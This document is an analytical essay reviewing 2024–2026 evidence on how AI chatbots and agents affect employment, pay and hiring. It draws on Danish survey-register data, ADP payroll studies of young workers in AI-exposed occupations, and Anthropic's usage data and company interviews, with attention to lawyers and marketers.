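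The June 2026 edition shows that the way people work with Claude depends heavily on the product. When people write a blog post or an article with Claude in a chat, the typical conversation has 13 rounds. In Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for longer tasks, the typical session has a single human prompt. A marketer who switches from chat to Claude Code goes from working with AI to delegating to it, perhaps without deciding to.

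Long-standing users of Claude delegate less than new ones. Claude also rated conversations as successful about 4 percentage points more often when the user had signed up at least six months earlier, after adjusting for the task and other differences. People may learn to get more out of AI with practice, or those who got little out of it may have stopped using it.

Delegating more doesn't seem to make people more worried about their jobs. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to how they used Claude. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects, and the most likely to think AI had made their skills more valuable. Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing theirs. The sample is far from representative, with about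 30% in computing jobs and 23% in management.

All of this comes from one company's customers, and the usage data can't show what happens to their jobs afterwards.

### New tasks in Danish workplaces

Better evidence about these jobs comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard worked with the national statistics office in late 2024 to survey people in 11 occupations, including legal professionals, marketing professionals, accountants and software developers. They invited 115,000 workers, and about 25,000 at 7,000 workplaces answered. Because they had chosen the workers from official registers, they could link each person's answers to monthly records of their earnings, hours and occupation.

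By then, about 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use, 21% allowed it and only 6% prohibited it, including in occupations that need high accuracy, such as law. Where employers did nothing, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work, compared with 93% where employers encouraged it, provided a company chatbot and offered training.

About 17% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks where employers had initiatives, compared with 8% where they had none. Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, 35% involved reviewing AI output for quality or for ethics and compliance, and 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. For example, marketers reported prompting AI for copy and revising the results, and legal professionals reported writing their organisation's rules on AI use.

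More than a third of the new work is therefore checking, as one would expect if people are moving from producing drafts to judging them. But the scale is still small. If each of those 17% of users had one new task, about six in every 100 would have a new checking task.

A new task isn't always a better one. Many teachers said they now had to detect homework written by AI, and 10% of the teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of it. Economists would count this as reinstatement because it is new work that only people do, but it probably doesn't make a teacher's expertise more valuable.

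### Pay and hours after two years

Humlum and Vestergaard tested whether chatbots had affected pay by comparing users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among non-users from the change among users, which cancels out anything that affected both groups equally. For example, if users' pay rose by 7% and non-users' pay by 6%, the estimated effect would be 1 percentage point.

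The estimated effects on earnings, hours and wages were all close to zero, and the margin of error rules out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. None of the 11 occupations, including law and marketing, showed a significant effect. Chatbots did not raise earnings even for people who used them every day, reported large productivity gains or had taken on new tasks.

The 2% limit is informative because Danish workers reported saving about 3% of their hours, according to *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (Merola, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), a review for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. If employers had passed all of that on as higher pay, the rise would have exceeded the limit and been detected. A 1% rise would have been too small to detect, so workers may have received up to about two-thirds of the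 gain, or none of it.

Some people gained by changing occupation. Chatbot users were more likely to switch, and by December 2024 the difference was roughly equivalent to an extra four in every 100 having moved to a new occupation full time. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. Together, these effects would raise users' average pay by only about half a percent, too little to show up in the overall result.

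Most of these moves were into IT support and office work, which don't require formal qualifications. AI may therefore do more to help people move into marketing, which anybody can enter, than into law, which requires a licence. The licence protects lawyers' pay but also keeps out people who could now do part of a lawyer's job.

Merola and colleagues found a similar pattern in other countries. In a representative survey of 5,512 Korean workers, those who used generative AI saved 3.8% of their active working time, about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, compared with the 5.4% of hours that American users reported saving. But the Korean workers who saved more time did not generally produce much more. In a separate survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, about 70% of firms used AI, yet more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity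 over the previous three years.

Workers keep some of the time AI saves them. In Korea, they spent part of it on leisure at work, although fewer than 10% of Danish users said they took more breaks and 85% said they did other tasks instead. Huxiu reports that an executive interviewed by Anthropic found staff were hiding that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs.

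The visible gains from AI mostly go to the company. In Anthropic's interviews, 55% of the uses of AI with a clear benefit raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while only 7% benefited employees directly. This may be one reason workers who report large gains are not paid more.

The Danish result fits the augmentation pattern, since new tasks appeared and pay and hours held steady, but it is just as consistent with chatbots having had little effect so far. The records end in December 2024, before AI agents were common. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that most use of Claude had still been conversational a year earlier. By August 2026, according to Wilmers and colleagues, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. A study of chatbots in 2024 can't show how an associate's pay changes when an agent drafts the whole contract.

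### Young workers in American payrolls

More recent figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows firms that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The study ranks occupations by exposure to AI, mainly using the 2023 test from *GPTs are GPTs*, and divides them into five groups.

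| Workers in the sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4% |
| Aged 35 to 40 | +11% |
| Aged 22 to 25 | about −2% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |

Overall, there is no sign of mass job losses. But young people's employment fell by 11% in jobs exposed to AI, while it grew by 10% in less exposed jobs. Their employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

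About half of the 19% comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it is not the share of young people who lost their jobs. The table implies that about 57% of the young workers were in the more exposed occupations in November 2022. For every 100 young workers at that date, the more exposed occupations therefore lost about six young workers and the less exposed ones gained about four.

The August 2026 version leads with a simpler comparison that doesn't adjust for changes affecting a whole firm, so its headline figure also can't be compared with the widely reported 13% and then 16% from earlier versions. Those were adjusted so that a company cutting all its hiring would not count as evidence about AI. Without the adjustment, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened by four points in about a year. The adjusted estimates still point the same way, but they have become more sensitive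 to technical choices.

The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or were dismissed. Hiring cuts affect beginners first because most beginners are new hires. For example, a firm of 100 people that loses ten a year has to hire ten to stay the same size. If it hires only five, its workforce shrinks by 5% but its hiring halves.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the Economic Index to separate occupations in which people mostly delegate to Claude from those in which they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This is the closest anyone has come to linking the conversational sense of augmentation to jobs. But it relies on the same rough classification and on usage data from one company's AI.

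Employment also fell for young people in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. It rose for experienced workers in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which they learn through practice and mentoring. A contract lawyer needs codified knowledge of the rules on limiting liability and tacit knowledge of when the other side will give way on a liability cap. AI can help beginners with the rules, but they have to be hired to gain the tacit knowledge.

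So far, employers have adjusted headcount but not base pay. The payroll figures for base pay would not show a cut in bonuses or shares, which make up much of the income of some senior lawyers and sales staff.

### Whether AI is the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Critics cited by Merola and colleagues argue that the decline began before ChatGPT came out, when the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates and firms sensitive to borrowing costs were cutting back. Many jobs exposed to AI are in such firms. On this account, young workers would have been hit even without AI, because they are the easiest to stop hiring.

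In reply, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect overall employment, but argue that rates don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. It persists when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs, and when they adjust for interest rates and remote work. Interest rates also don't obviously explain why the decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly delegate to AI.

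Education is harder to adjust for. The gap shrinks when the comparison is limited to occupations with similar levels of education. Perhaps graduates had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI is good at what people learn at university, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Earlier trends are also a concern, because exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging in some periods before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. But by November 2022 their relative positions were roughly back to pre-pandemic levels. The later decline therefore took young workers in exposed jobs below their pre-pandemic relative position, rather than just reversing a pandemic boom.

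The gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations. According to *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the difference is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. Few marketers work in those fields, so the difference may matter less for them.

I would expect interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom to explain part of the early decline.

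 They are a much weaker explanation for a gap that was still growing in mid-2026.

### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

If AI is causing the decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations, the decline should be steeper at firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut young workers more than other workplaces had. Hiring, departures and total wages at these workplaces had not changed differently either, even where the employer had also paid for chatbots and training.

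This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI, but other studies of firms have reached different conclusions. In Britain, Klein Teeselink (2025) found that firms with high exposure to AI had reduced junior employment. Merola and colleagues consider the study potentially the strongest evidence of wider effects, but note that it relies on LinkedIn profiles, which overrepresent professionals. It also covers only 30 months, so other events in that period could explain the reduction.

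In the United States, Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) found that junior employment fell at firms that had adopted generative AI relative to firms that had not. They identified adopters from job advertisements, but Humlum and Vestergaard doubt how well these capture the use of ordinary tools like chatbots. A law firm that gives every associate a chatbot but never advertises for AI skills would count as a non-adopter. The study may therefore be comparing firms that build AI systems with all other firms.

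The Danish comparison also has weaknesses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), who argue that comparing adopters with non-adopters has four problems. All four could apply to law firms.

Firms don't adopt AI at random. If growing firms adopt it first, their growth can hide the loss of junior jobs to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard partly address this by checking that adopters and non-adopters followed similar trends before ChatGPT's release.

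It is also hard to measure who has adopted AI. In Denmark, 76% of workers whose employers only encouraged chatbot use had used them, compared with 41% of those whose employers did nothing. With a gap of 35 percentage points, comparing the two groups would capture only about a third of the effect of going from no use to universal use. If universal use cut junior employment by 10%, the comparison would show a drop of about 3.5%. The gap rises to 52 points where employers also provided company chatbots and training, so it is more informative that the comparison there also found no effect.

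Firms may also change their hiring before they adopt AI. For example, a law firm partner who expects AI to draft contracts in two years may hire fewer associates now.

One firm's use of AI can reduce hiring at another. If a company's legal department uses AI to handle routine contracts, its outside law firm needs fewer associates even if the law firm doesn't use AI. Hiring then falls at both for the same reason, so comparing them doesn't reveal AI's effect on hiring.

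These objections explain how the Danish study could have missed an effect, but they are not evidence that there was one. Taken too far, they would make the claim impossible to test, because any result could be attributed to firms that hadn't yet adopted AI. On balance, the Danish study makes it unlikely that chatbots caused most of the decline in young people's employment in Denmark up to 2024. It doesn't show what effect agents have had since then, a period in which the American gap has kept widening.

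### Unemployment and hiring plans

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in recent American graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the labour market, compared with earlier summers. One might expect a rise if young people were losing out on the scale described above. Recent graduates' unemployment also didn't rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly either.

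This result and the payroll study can both be right. If a graduate who would have become a paralegal takes a job in a shop instead, the unemployment rate doesn't change, but the payroll figures show one fewer young worker in an exposed job and one more in a less exposed job. The unemployment figures also come from a survey, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that such surveys are too imprecise to track small groups.

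Anthropic's own economists reached a similar conclusion in March 2026. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but suggestive evidence that firms had slowed their hiring of young people in exposed occupations. Fortune (2026) notes the tension between these findings and the 2025 prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

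*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the 58 companies Anthropic interviewed said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the position had been eliminated. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

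One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an AI agent began checking documents against its approval rules. When such rules are written down, as in a playbook or a list of permitted claims, AI can take over part of the checking that is supposed to be left to lawyers and marketers. Another company decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query its data themselves. Neely objects that juniors learn what to question by writing and defending those queries.

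Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that Anthropic chose the companies for their variety, so the two-thirds figure describes these companies, not the economy as a whole. People may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

Executives in the four-country survey forecast that AI would cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a 0.5% rise. In a firm of 1,000 people, the executives' forecast would mean seven fewer jobs and the employees' forecast five more. Executives decide whom to hire, but their forecasts may be no more accurate than those of employees.

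### Lawyers and marketers

The payroll study's main result concerns workers aged 22 to 25, which excludes most new lawyers. Americans usually spend four years at college and three at law school, so few qualify before they are 25. The younger group includes paralegals and junior marketers but hardly any associates, who are mostly in the next group, aged 26 to 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found much smaller differences between exposed and less exposed occupations in that older group. Associates may be safer because they have a scarcer qualification, or AI may affect them later.

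When companies adopt AI, their outside lawyers may be affected before their employees. Huxiu reports that nine of the companies Anthropic interviewed had cut outsourcing in areas such as software development, customer service and legal work. A law firm that loses this work may hire fewer associates even if it has not decided to replace them with AI.

American marketing vacancies fell by more than 8% in 2025, which fits the payroll figures for young workers, but advertising budgets and interest rates also affect hiring. The loss of freelance writing work is clearer. Neither decline shows whether experienced marketers with steady jobs have lost anything, and the Danish records suggest that they had not by the end of 2024.

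A telemarketing experiment cited by Merola and colleagues comes closer to testing a restructured role. AI identified likely customers, and salespeople tried to persuade them. The role remained but required more skill. Skilled salespeople performed better, but weaker ones could do worse because AI had left them with a higher proportion of difficult cases.

### Results that would count against augmentation

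In the ADP data, employment and base pay for experienced workers in AI-exposed jobs had not fallen by June 2026 compared with similar workers elsewhere. A relative fall in their employment or pay would be the clearest evidence against augmentation.

The next few years will also show whether young people are starting later or not at all. People who were 22 in November 2022 turned 26 in 2026. The gap should stay confined to the youngest group if employers are only hiring young people later, but it will spread to workers aged 26 to 30, and later to those in their thirties, if the people they turned away never enter the field.

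Rising pay for experienced workers would not be enough to show that AI augments their work. If firms train fewer beginners, experienced lawyers become scarce, and their pay may rise even if AI has not made them more productive. The role would then seem to follow the augmentation pattern for years while the profession shrank. Any test of that pattern therefore has to count beginners too, including those firms would otherwise have hired.

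A decline in the skill these jobs require would be harder to detect. Payroll data can show falling pay but not looser hiring requirements, which can appear in job advertisements. Since advertisements don't show what people end up earning, researchers would need to link the two sources for the same occupations, as Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys to pay records.

Augmentation would gain support if the gap for young workers closed while AI use kept growing, or if a new round of the Danish survey showed that workplaces relying on agents still hired as many juniors as other workplaces. The survey result would be especially persuasive if those workplaces had used agents for at least a year, since a firm can keep its usual intake for a while before it decides how many beginners it needs.
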